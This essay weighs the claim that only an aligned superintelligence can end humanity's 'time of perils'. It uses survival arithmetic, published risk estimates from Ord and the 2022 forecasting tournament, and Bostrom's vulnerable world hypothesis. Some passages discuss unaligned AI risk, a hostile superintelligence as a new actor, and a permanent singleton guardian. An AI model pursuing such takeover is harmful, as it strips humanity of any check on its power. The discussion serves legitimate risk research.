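# Whether Only Superintelligent Defense Can End a Technological Time of Perils

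## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The term "time of perils" refers to a limited period in which humanity runs an unusually high risk of destroying itself, and after which, if it survives, the risk falls to a very low level. Many people who study such risks think the period began with nuclear weapons and that engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence are increasing the danger. They disagree about what could end it. Some put their hopes in wiser institutions or growing wealth, others in better defenses or settling other planets. Still others think none of these would be enough, and that the danger will last until a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, takes over protecting the world.

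The strongest published statement of this last view is Torres's (2019) book chapter, *Superintelligence and the future of governance*. Torres argues that destructive technology is spreading to small groups and individuals, and that the "only plausible escape" is a "supersingleton", a single world order with a friendly superintelligence in charge. Torres hedges this once, with the words "at least from our present vantage point". The claim therefore covers only the options visible in 2019, and a reader could accept it and still expect a better option to turn up. It is still a bold claim, because it is true only if every other known option fails.

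### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "time of perils" is older than the worry about AI. In *Pale Blue Dot*, a book about space exploration, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined a history that might repeat itself on many worlds. Life forms, intelligence evolves, and the inhabitants then gain enormous powers through science almost overnight. Some civilizations limit their use of those powers and "safely pass through the time of perils", while the rest perish.

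Sagan thought humanity had entered this stage within living memory, and expected it to last a few centuries. His list of self-made dangers included greenhouse gases, chemicals that attack the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, biological warfare joined to molecular biology, and the technology for deflecting asteroids, which someone could also use to aim one at the Earth. He expected more dangers to follow, but did not list AI. His ways out were self-restraint and settlements on other worlds, not protection by a guardian. But he did judge humanity's short-term prospects to be worse, and its long-term prospects better, than one would guess from the age of the species alone, because the same technology that lets a species wipe itself out also lets it leave its planet.

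Philosophers have since turned the image into a quantitative hypothesis. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models a perilous period of N centuries, each with the same high risk r, followed by a much lower level that he calls post-peril risk. The chance of surviving the period is (1 − r)^N. He sets r at 20 percent a century to represent the pessimists' view. At that level, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two such centuries, 33 percent for five and 11 percent for ten, so it probably would not survive a long time of perils. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis, because the pessimists' reason for thinking that risk is high now (new technology can destroy more) is equally a reason to expect it to be higher later.

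### What counts as a catastrophe

A risk estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome it covers, and writers in this field use two very different thresholds. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second category includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses a lower threshold, civilizational devastation, which he defines as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. Civilizational devastation would be the worst event in recorded history, but humanity could still recover from it.

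Bostrom set the lower bar, civilizational devastation, for his vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. An argument that civilizational devastation is likely each century does not show that existential catastrophe is, though the two are easily confused. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity, for example, would be a civilizational devastation and quite possibly nothing like an existential catastrophe.

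### How yearly risk adds up

The yearly risk, or hazard rate, h, is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. If h stays constant, the chance of getting through two years is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of getting through a century is about 90 percent, and the chance of getting through a thousand years is 37 percent.

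| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 37 percent | under 0.01 percent | practically zero |
| 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | under 0.01 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 99.9 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

Thorstad's 20 percent a century is about 0.22 percent a year, which falls between the 1 percent and 0.1 percent rows, closer to the second. Each row has a tenth of the yearly risk of the row above it, so the chance of survival takes ten times as long to fall to the same level, but under any constant risk above zero it keeps falling toward zero.

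The formula is exact only if h is known and constant. If h changes over time, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the chances of surviving each year. If h is uncertain, putting its average into the formula understates the chance of long-term survival. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or zero. The average is 0.1 percent, for which the table gives a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. The correct figure is about 57 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that there is no risk at all.

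### Risks of staying and risks of moving

The formula describes a state risk, one that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. In the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the example is an asteroid strike: without any means of deflection, the chance of being hit by 2030 is higher than the chance of being hit by 2029. A transition risk is one that the world runs once, in passing from one condition to another, and it does not in general grow with the time the passage takes. Building the first superintelligence is the usual example. (Bostrom, who seems to have introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, wrote "step risk"; "transition risk" is the philosopher Toby Ord's term, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out.)

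The same EA Forum entry argues that most of the danger probably lies in transitions, because natural risks are mostly state risks, human-made risks are mostly transition risks, and human-made risks make up most of the total. This would undercut the case for a superintelligent guardian, but the inference looks hasty. Nuclear arsenals are human-made, and their cumulative risk grows every year they stand ready. The same would be true of cheap tools for making pathogens, once they exist. The view that technology has put the world in a lasting time of perils implies that a good part of human-made risk is state risk.

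On that picture, a superintelligence is a single dangerous step out of a dangerous condition. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to that of a heart patient who can accept the risk of surgery now or the mounting risk of going without it. Suppose the step carried a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe, and success removed all later risk. A world that took the step would have a 90 percent chance of surviving for any length of time. By the survival formula, a world that stayed put with an annual risk of 0.1 percent would fall below a 90 percent chance after about 105 years. Staying put therefore gives better odds for about a century, after which the step's advantage keeps growing.

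It does not follow that anyone should hurry. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, waiting a year lowers the chance of survival by a thousandth, so the wait is worthwhile if a year of safety work raises the chance that the step to superintelligence succeeds by a larger proportion. Damon Binder reached a rule of this kind in 2021, in a model that Bostrom summarizes. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* describes a similar tradeoff, in which delay leaves the world exposed for longer to other technologies, such as synthetic biology, but tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with the rest.

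Bostrom writes in his paper that existential risk without superintelligence "looks set to increase", which is close to what Torres needs, but his calculations do not depend on that claim and so are not evidence for it. He calculates from the point of view of people now alive, and the disease in his analogy is mostly ageing. He finds that an immediate launch would lengthen lives as long as the chance of annihilation stays below 97 percent. That figure comes from comparing 40 remaining years of life with 1,400, so it does not measure how dangerous pathogens or nuclear weapons are. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, he judged in the book that the state risks of the world before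 advanced AI were low relative to the risk of the step to advanced AI.

### Two things inside one guardian

Torres's "supersingleton" combines two separable ideas. The first is an aligned superintelligence, an AI of the kind described above that does what its designers or humanity intend. Because an aligned system is by definition one that was built successfully, a claim about what it would do leaves out the risk of trying to build one and getting something else.

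The other is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any internal or external threat to its rule and control the major features of its domain. A friendly superintelligence with no rivals would be a singleton, as would a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that enforces itself because its followers treat one another better than they treat non-followers. A singleton could leave many different people and groups to pursue their own ends, and a superintelligent one might do so little beyond keeping the peace that its subjects would hardly notice it.

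A singleton can exist without superintelligence, and an aligned superintelligence could advise governments or design vaccines without ruling anything. Torres's conclusion requires both, so it matters which one would make the world safe. If safety comes from a single authority that can stop arms races and enforce bans everywhere, a human world government might work as well, and superintelligence is one means among several. But if it comes from defenses that a superintelligence invents, nobody has to govern the world.

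### Four premises

The claim that only a superintelligence can end the time of perils breaks into four parts, and each can be true or false whatever the others are:

1. The yearly risk of catastrophe from technology is high.
2. That risk does not fall by itself.
3. An aligned superintelligence would bring it down and keep it down.
4. Nothing weaker would.

Estimates of risk bear on the first, but they need to show how much of the danger comes from AI itself, since a superintelligence is a strange remedy for a danger that consists mainly of building one. The second would fail if, for example, richer societies came to spend so much on safety that the risk shrank without any special effort to end it. If the third failed, there might be no way to end the danger, and "time of perils" would be the wrong name for the situation.

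The word "only" depends entirely on the fourth. Someone can believe that the world is very dangerous, that it won't become safer naturally, and that an aligned superintelligence would fix it, yet still reject the claim because they think something else would also work. Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-term risks quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, holds roughly that position. He thinks the yearly risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, and gives seven reasons. One is aligned AI that blocks threats from misaligned AI "and many other things". The others are wealth that protects against natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilization against pathogens, ways for neutral countries to survive a nuclear winter, local production that can regrow after a disruption, colonies in space, and stable policy. The last also involves AI, in the form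 of police systems that could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman's list comes from a 2022 forum comment and contains more assertion than argument. A defender of Torres could also reply that perhaps nobody could invent those sensors and shelters in time without a superintelligence. But that reply replaces Torres's claim about a superintelligence in power with a claim about one that invents the defenses.

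The claim that nothing weaker would work is the hardest of the four to establish because it is a universal negative. One adequate alternative would refute it, but the failure of every known alternative would not prove it, since there may be others that nobody has thought of. It is also easy to compare the options unfairly. An aligned superintelligence exists so far only as a description, so one can assume it works perfectly while counting budget cuts and staff mistakes against treaties and laboratories. A fair comparison either assumes that both sides work as intended or counts the ways in which both can fail.

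Thorstad's paper argues at length against the time of perils hypothesis and examines growing wisdom and economic growth as ways out. It leaves open whether AI might end the period, saying in a footnote that the questions are too difficult to settle in one paper. If his objections succeed, they rule out rivals to superintelligence, which helps Torres's case at least as much as it hurts it.

### Ending the danger or holding it down

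A measure can make the world much safer for a while without ending the time of perils. A world with an annual risk of 0.1 percent has a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If a treaty cuts the risk to a hundredth of that level for two centuries and then collapses, the chance rises to 45 percent. A permanent cut would raise it to 99 percent.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, and even an institution that removed all existential risk for N centuries would add only N centuries' worth of value. He finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now.

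Holding is still useful, because a world that holds the risk down for two hundred years has that long to find a permanent solution, which might be a superintelligence built slowly and carefully. A good holding measure can therefore remove most of the urgency from Torres's claim without refuting it.

A defense that has to be renewed repeatedly is harder to sustain than it looks. Suppose a defense stops every catastrophe while it works, but each generation must renew it, once every fifty years, with a 95 percent chance of success. If any lapse were fatal, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be 36 percent, about the same as with no defense and a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. This calculation overstates the danger because real lapses are seldom fatal at once, but it shows that the danger shifts from the weapons themselves to a failure to maintain the defense.

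A superintelligent guardian faces the same sum, since it would have to stay aligned and stay in power. Bostrom thought a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every challenge from within. That kind of permanence would end the time of perils rather than just hold off the danger. It would also remove the ordinary remedies for bad government. Today people can leave a failing state, or a better-run rival can displace it, but a singleton would leave people nowhere else to go and have no rivals. If a permanent singleton turned out badly enough, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

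## Estimating the yearly risk and how much of it comes from AI

Assessing Torres's first premise, that technology keeps the yearly risk of catastrophe high, requires a figure for that risk. Published estimates seldom give one directly. Most cover a long period, such as a century, and most include the risk from AI. Getting a usable figure therefore means converting the estimate to a yearly rate and subtracting the risk from AI.

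### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If the yearly risk h is constant, then (1 − h)^100 = 5/6, and h comes to about 0.18 percent. Ord also gives a figure for each cause:

| Cause | Chance over a century | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105 percent |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034 percent |
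| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034 percent |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020 percent |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 percent |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 percent |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 percent |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 percent |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 percent |

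The "other human-made risks" are permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Nuclear war and climate change add little to the total because Ord counts only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers.

These estimates are one well-informed person's judgments. Ord says they should show the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, calls even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a topic. It seems fair to doubt the largest estimates most, because there is no record of past engineered pandemics or rogue superintelligences from which to work out a frequency, whereas astronomers can count asteroids.

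### Taking AI out

The risk of building a superintelligence is not a reason to build one, just as deaths during surgery are not a reason to operate.

A defender could reply that somebody will build a misaligned system anyway, and that an aligned one would prevent this if it came first. That may well be right, but it is a reason to make sure the first superintelligence is aligned, and it would hold even if no other technology were dangerous. Torres argues from the spread of destructive technology to small groups, and that argument has to rest on the risk that does not come from AI.

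Ord attributes most of the risk to AI. If the risks are independent, dividing the chance of surviving all of them (5/6) by the chance of surviving AI (9/10) gives a 92.6 percent chance of surviving the rest. The remaining risk is therefore 7.4 percent a century, or about 0.08 percent a year. Subtracting one in ten from one in six gives slightly less (0.07 percent a year), and combining the other rows of the table gives slightly more (0.09 percent). Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses the subtraction but still gets about 0.08 percent, because he spreads the result over the years up to 2100 rather than a full century.

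The rows for "unforeseen" and "other" risks make up nearly 60 percent of this remainder. Without them, the yearly risk falls to about 0.04 percent, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics. Ord's figure of 0.08 percent is therefore mostly a guess about dangers that nobody has yet described or that remain speculative.

It is also unclear which risks count as AI risk. The forum post on Ord's figures points out that "unaligned AI" could mean systems that defy their operators, systems that obey but make mistakes, or systems that serve a malicious owner. If Ord meant only the first, some AI risk remains in the other rows. A terrorist could also use a chatbot to help design a virus, and Clancy thinks AI is probably lowering the barriers to such weapons. That risk belongs in the background, because it exists even if nobody builds a superintelligence.

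### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the most systematic attempt to improve on individual guesses. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people who have accurately predicted the answers to questions that resolve within a year or two. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and existential risk in general.

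Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and later showed everyone the other groups' arguments. People could revise their forecasts at every stage. The organizers offered prizes for persuasive arguments and for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030. On the long-range questions, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

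The discussion changed few minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert's final estimate was a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, compared with 9 percent and 1 percent for the median superforecaster. "Catastrophe" meant that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, a slightly lower threshold than Bostrom's 15 percent. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remain, which leaves out the dystopias and permanent collapses that Ord includes.

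The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the AI experts' median forecast was 12 percent for an AI catastrophe and 3 percent for extinction caused by AI, while the superforecasters' medians were 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. The table below removes these AI risks using the same division as for Ord and spreads the remaining risk evenly over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

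| Forecaster and outcome | Yearly risk, all causes | Yearly risk without AI | Chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.18 percent | 0.08 percent | 46 percent |
| Experts, extinction | 0.08 percent | 0.04 percent | 67 percent |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.013 percent | 0.008 percent | 92 percent |
| Experts, over 10 percent dead | 0.29 percent | 0.12 percent | 29 percent |
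| Superforecasters, over 10 percent dead | 0.12 percent | 0.09 percent | 39 percent |

The last column assumes that the rate never changes, which is doubtful over a thousand years. Removing AI cuts the experts' estimates by half or more, but it cuts the superforecasters' estimate of catastrophe by only about a quarter. The superforecasters consider nuclear war the most likely cause of catastrophe, at 4 percent by 2100. Without AI, the two groups nearly agree on the risk of catastrophe, but the experts' estimate of extinction risk is still five times the superforecasters'.

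The rows for extinction are less reliable than they look. Subtracting the AI risk leaves the superforecasters with a 0.62 percent risk of extinction by 2100, but their medians for nuclear war, engineered and natural pathogens, and non-human causes such as asteroids add up to only 0.09 percent. They may have had other causes in mind. The gap could also arise because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. If three people each fear a different cause, the median for each cause is close to zero, while the median for the total is not. Based on the named causes alone, the superforecasters' yearly risk of extinction without AI would be about 0.001 percent, which would hardly make this a time of perils. The expert rows have a different weakness, since the AI figure comes from some thirty AI specialists and the total from experts in all fields.

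### Clancy's peril rates

Clancy, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster science does more harm than good. He uses "time of perils" narrowly, to mean a period in which people can engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones, so his figures exclude risk from rogue AI.

He starts from the tournament's forecasts of an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity. The superforecasters gave this a 4 percent chance by 2100, and the biosecurity experts gave it about 10 percent. The experts' forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply a yearly risk of 0.18 percent until 2030, 0.35 percent from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05 percent from 2050 to 2100.

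Clancy's explanation for the steep fall in forecast danger after 2050 is that many forecasters expect the world to have changed beyond recognition by then, perhaps because of AI. He uses their forecasts of extinction and of explosive economic growth to estimate how likely they think such a change is, and raises the pandemic forecasts to what they would be without it. He then fits the result to a simple pattern in which the risk stays low until some date and then jumps permanently to a higher level. Finally, he converts the pandemic forecasts into deaths by assuming that a pandemic in the range that kills 1 to 10 percent of humanity kills 2 percent on average, and that a larger one short of extinction kills 20 percent.

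| Yearly rate | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying in an engineered pandemic, before the jump | 0.002 percent | 0.0075 percent |
| The same risk, after the jump | 0.0041 percent | 0.046 percent |
| Risk of human extinction, after the jump | 0.0002 percent | 0.0228 percent |

The jump comes in about 2037 or 2038. The first two rows give the average person's risk of dying, not the risk that a catastrophe happens. Clancy compares them with Covid-19, which killed about 0.1 percent of humanity in 2021. The increase the superforecasters expect is equivalent to one extra year like that every 48 years, and the increase the experts expect is equivalent to one every two and a half years. Only the last row gives the kind of yearly risk that Torres's argument needs, and there the groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters.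 He also warns that the evidence for any rise in risk is weak, since the changes are mostly smaller than the spread of opinion and only 14 biosecurity experts took part.

His correction for a transformed world also shows that the subtraction is incomplete, because it removes AI as a cause of disaster but not as a possible protection against other disasters. If Ord or the tournament's forecasters expected a well-behaved superintelligence to suppress other dangers, their estimates for pandemics and war are already lower because of it. For instance, if Ord's remaining 7.4 percent all fell in the next fifty years because a superintelligence ended the danger after that, the yearly risk until then would be 0.15 percent, not 0.08. The figures without AI may therefore understate the danger in a world that never builds a superintelligence, though probably not by a factor of ten.

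### What has changed since 2022

The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organizers went back to a few participants in May 2023 and that most stood by their estimates. But between the summer of 2022 and 2023, forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus raised their estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe from 30 to 38 percent, and of one caused by AI from 6 to 15 percent. AI can account for the whole increase, in which case the risk from other causes stayed about the same.

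By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology.

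This is a reason to raise the estimate of the risk from AI. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, but at 1 percent assuming human-level AI exists by 2070. The experts' corresponding estimates were 2 and 6 percent. Faster AI progress might also raise the background risk by making pathogens easier to design, but the questions that have resolved so far provide little evidence about that.

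The check also did not show which group to believe. On questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a rule that assumed no change. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these short-range questions and beliefs about extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely the longer it would be before they could be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

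This disagreement seems to stem from the lack of a base rate. For natural pandemics, which have centuries of data, the medians were 4 and 8 percent, and *The Extinction Tournament* considers both reasonable readings of the record. The large disagreements were about events that have never happened. Who took part may matter too. Commenters on the institute's announcement note that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out. Another commenter points to a survey of the public in which asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on practiced forecasters, which is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could far exceed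 the differences in the tables above.

### Whether delay raises or lowers the total

Even rough numbers can be useful if a decision depends on comparing two quantities and one is much larger. In *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, Stephen McAleese compares the risk from AI with all other existential risk. His rule of thumb is that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is relatively large, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively small.

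McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He compares this yearly reduction with the risks that build up steadily, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, which by Ord's figures total about 0.003 percent a year, some 300 times less. If these were the only other dangers, he writes, humanity could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence.

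Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks together come to about 8 percent this century, close to the 10 percent for AI. McAleese treats them as single dangerous steps, each of which might come before or after superintelligence, and concludes that a short delay probably still helps but a delay of several centuries probably does not. Spread evenly over the century, these risks would add about 0.09 percent a year, only about a tenth of the gain from a year of research.

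The rule of thumb about large and small risks is a little misleading, because the case for waiting depends on how fast research lowers the risk from AI, not on how large that risk is. If the risk were 50 percent and no work could reduce it, waiting would not make AI any safer. The figure of one percentage point a year is a guess, and McAleese expects the gains to shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. On Ord's figures, delay stops reducing the total risk once a year of research lowers the AI risk by less than about a tenth of a point. If research does lower it by a full point a year, the background risk would have to reach about 1 percent a year, or 63 percent a century, before hurrying made the world safer. None of the estimates of existential catastrophe or extinction above is close to that, so hurrying would be safer only if safety research progressed very slowly or the background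 risk grew roughly tenfold.

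## Judging whether technology keeps the world vulnerable

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known explanation of why the danger should last, which estimates of yearly risk do not explain. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) introduces it by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far are white (beneficial), and the rest are shades of gray (somewhat harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody seems to have drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People cannot put balls back, so if the urn contains a black ball and they keep drawing, somebody will eventually draw it.

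### If nuclear weapons had been easy

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from a few common materials, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but telling other physicists why they should stop publishing would have spread it, and few would have stopped without a reason. A government could have banned nuclear physics, though it could not have explained the ban in public. Dismissed students would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method themselves. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate the ingredients, which were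 everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live with informants, police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody left can assemble a bomb, but the knowledge survives, so whoever rebuilds faces the same danger.

The story shows how little anyone in 1933 could have known about which kind of world they lived in, though it does not show that any such discovery is waiting to be made. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. His expert intuition failed because the explosion depended on physics that was only a few decades old.

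### What the hypothesis says exactly

The hypothesis is that if people go on developing technology, they will sooner or later gain capabilities that will very probably bring about civilizational devastation, unless the world has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He chose civilizational devastation, the lower of the two thresholds described earlier, because a disaster of that size would already justify drastic changes in how people govern the world. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but does not develop it.

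The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where countries see their vital security interests at stake.
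3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Superintelligence is not part of this definition. A superintelligent guardian would be one way out of the semi-anarchic condition, since it could do both the policing and the governing, but the hypothesis does not imply that it is the only way. Bostrom looks to surveillance and global governance run by people.

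### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which differ in who does the damage and why.

"Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it needs to be to create this vulnerability, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could produce one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same effort could produce a disease that can kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because one successful group would be enough. Threats of punishment do not stop people who accept their own destruction. Protection therefore requires intercepting anyone who starts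 to prepare an attack, and enough global governance to ensure that every state monitors its own territory.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful and fairly normal actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, many on submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate, so striking first brought little advantage. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other was about to. Better domestic policing does nothing about this and might make it worse, since states have used the same powers of control to wage war on each other. The remedy is global governance strong enough to bind states. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create such incentives, so a race to build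 a guardian could itself be a Type-2a vulnerability.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have reason to do a little harm, and together they devastate civilization. The example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive than ours and heads for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Bostrom suggests that if an action would devastate civilization once half of humanity took it, a private gain of less than 1 percent of a person's income might be enough to get half of humanity to take it. Protection here also calls for global governance, to make every state adopt and enforce the necessary rules. Constant surveillance is usually unnecessary, because pollution builds up slowly and a few violators make little difference.

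Type-0 covers accidents that nobody saw coming. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a particle physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the Earth. Physicists have analyzed this risk and consider it negligible, but such analyses can be wrong. Scientists predicted that a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test would release 6 megatons, and it released 15. A disaster counts as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck rather than rivalry, meaning that even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. Treaties and police therefore give little protection against it. More caution and better risk assessment might help, as long as nobody less careful then runs the experiment.

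Torres bases the argument on the spread of destructive power to small groups, which is a Type-1 vulnerability. A world that had dealt with every Type-1 vulnerability could still destroy itself in a war between states.

### How vulnerabilities open and close

A vulnerability opens when the dangerous capability becomes available, which for easy nukes would be the day someone discovers the method. The vulnerability closes when a protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, or when technology regresses so far that people can no longer cause the damage. If neither ever happens, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology that can deal with nuclear explosions.

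A world stabilizes a vulnerability when it changes its policing or governance enough to prevent the disaster while the dangerous capability still exists. That protection lasts only as long as the institutions do, whereas closing the vulnerability ends the danger, at least from that technology.

Whether a vulnerability is open depends on more than the laws of nature. Nielsen first thought it depended on physics and a civilization's level of technology, but he later changed his mind. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can make. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. On this view, whether a technology is a black ball depends on what else has already been drawn from the urn.

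Under the hypothesis, devastation also becomes extremely likely at some point, but the yearly risk need not be constant. The hypothesis doesn't specify the risk before that point, which could be close to zero. Afterwards the risk could be so high that an unprotected civilization lasts only a few years. Suppose a ruinous discovery is certain to come within the next 200 years and is equally likely to come in any of them. The chance that it comes next year is 0.5 percent. If a century passes without it, the chance for the following year is 1 percent, even though nobody has become more reckless. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a survival formula with a fixed yearly rate is a poor model of this kind of danger.

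Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and adds only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. So the hypothesis describes one way the danger could persist, but it cannot establish that the yearly risk is high today or that it will remain so.

### Counting the people who could act

The yearly risk from a Type-1 vulnerability can be roughly estimated. The number of people able to cause a catastrophe, multiplied by the fraction who try in a given year, gives the expected number of attempts per year. Multiplying this by the chance that an attempt succeeds gives the yearly risk, as long as the result is small.

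Suppose 30,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe, each has a one in 100,000 chance of trying in any given year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The expected number of attempts is 0.3 a year, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.3 percent. Nobody would try in about three years out of four, but civilization would still have only an even chance of lasting 231 years.

A tenfold increase in the number of capable people raises the risk as much as a tenfold increase in malice. But the number of capable people seems more likely to change quickly, because better equipment or software can do the part of the work that used to require years of training.

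The method's main weakness is its inputs. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but he has no count of them. He can point to Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. These groups show that some people are willing, but also that willingness and money do not guarantee ability. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that skill and willingness are unrelated. If people who spend ten years learning biology are less inclined to mass murder than the average person, the method overstates the risk.

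### A superintelligence as one more actor

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses a version of this calculation to argue that the spread of biotechnology could matter more than superintelligence. He starts from the premise that an intelligence can't hurt anyone unless it has something to act through, such as weapons, laboratories or words. People already control the dangerous ones, so a hostile superintelligence would at first be one more actor among those able to end civilization.

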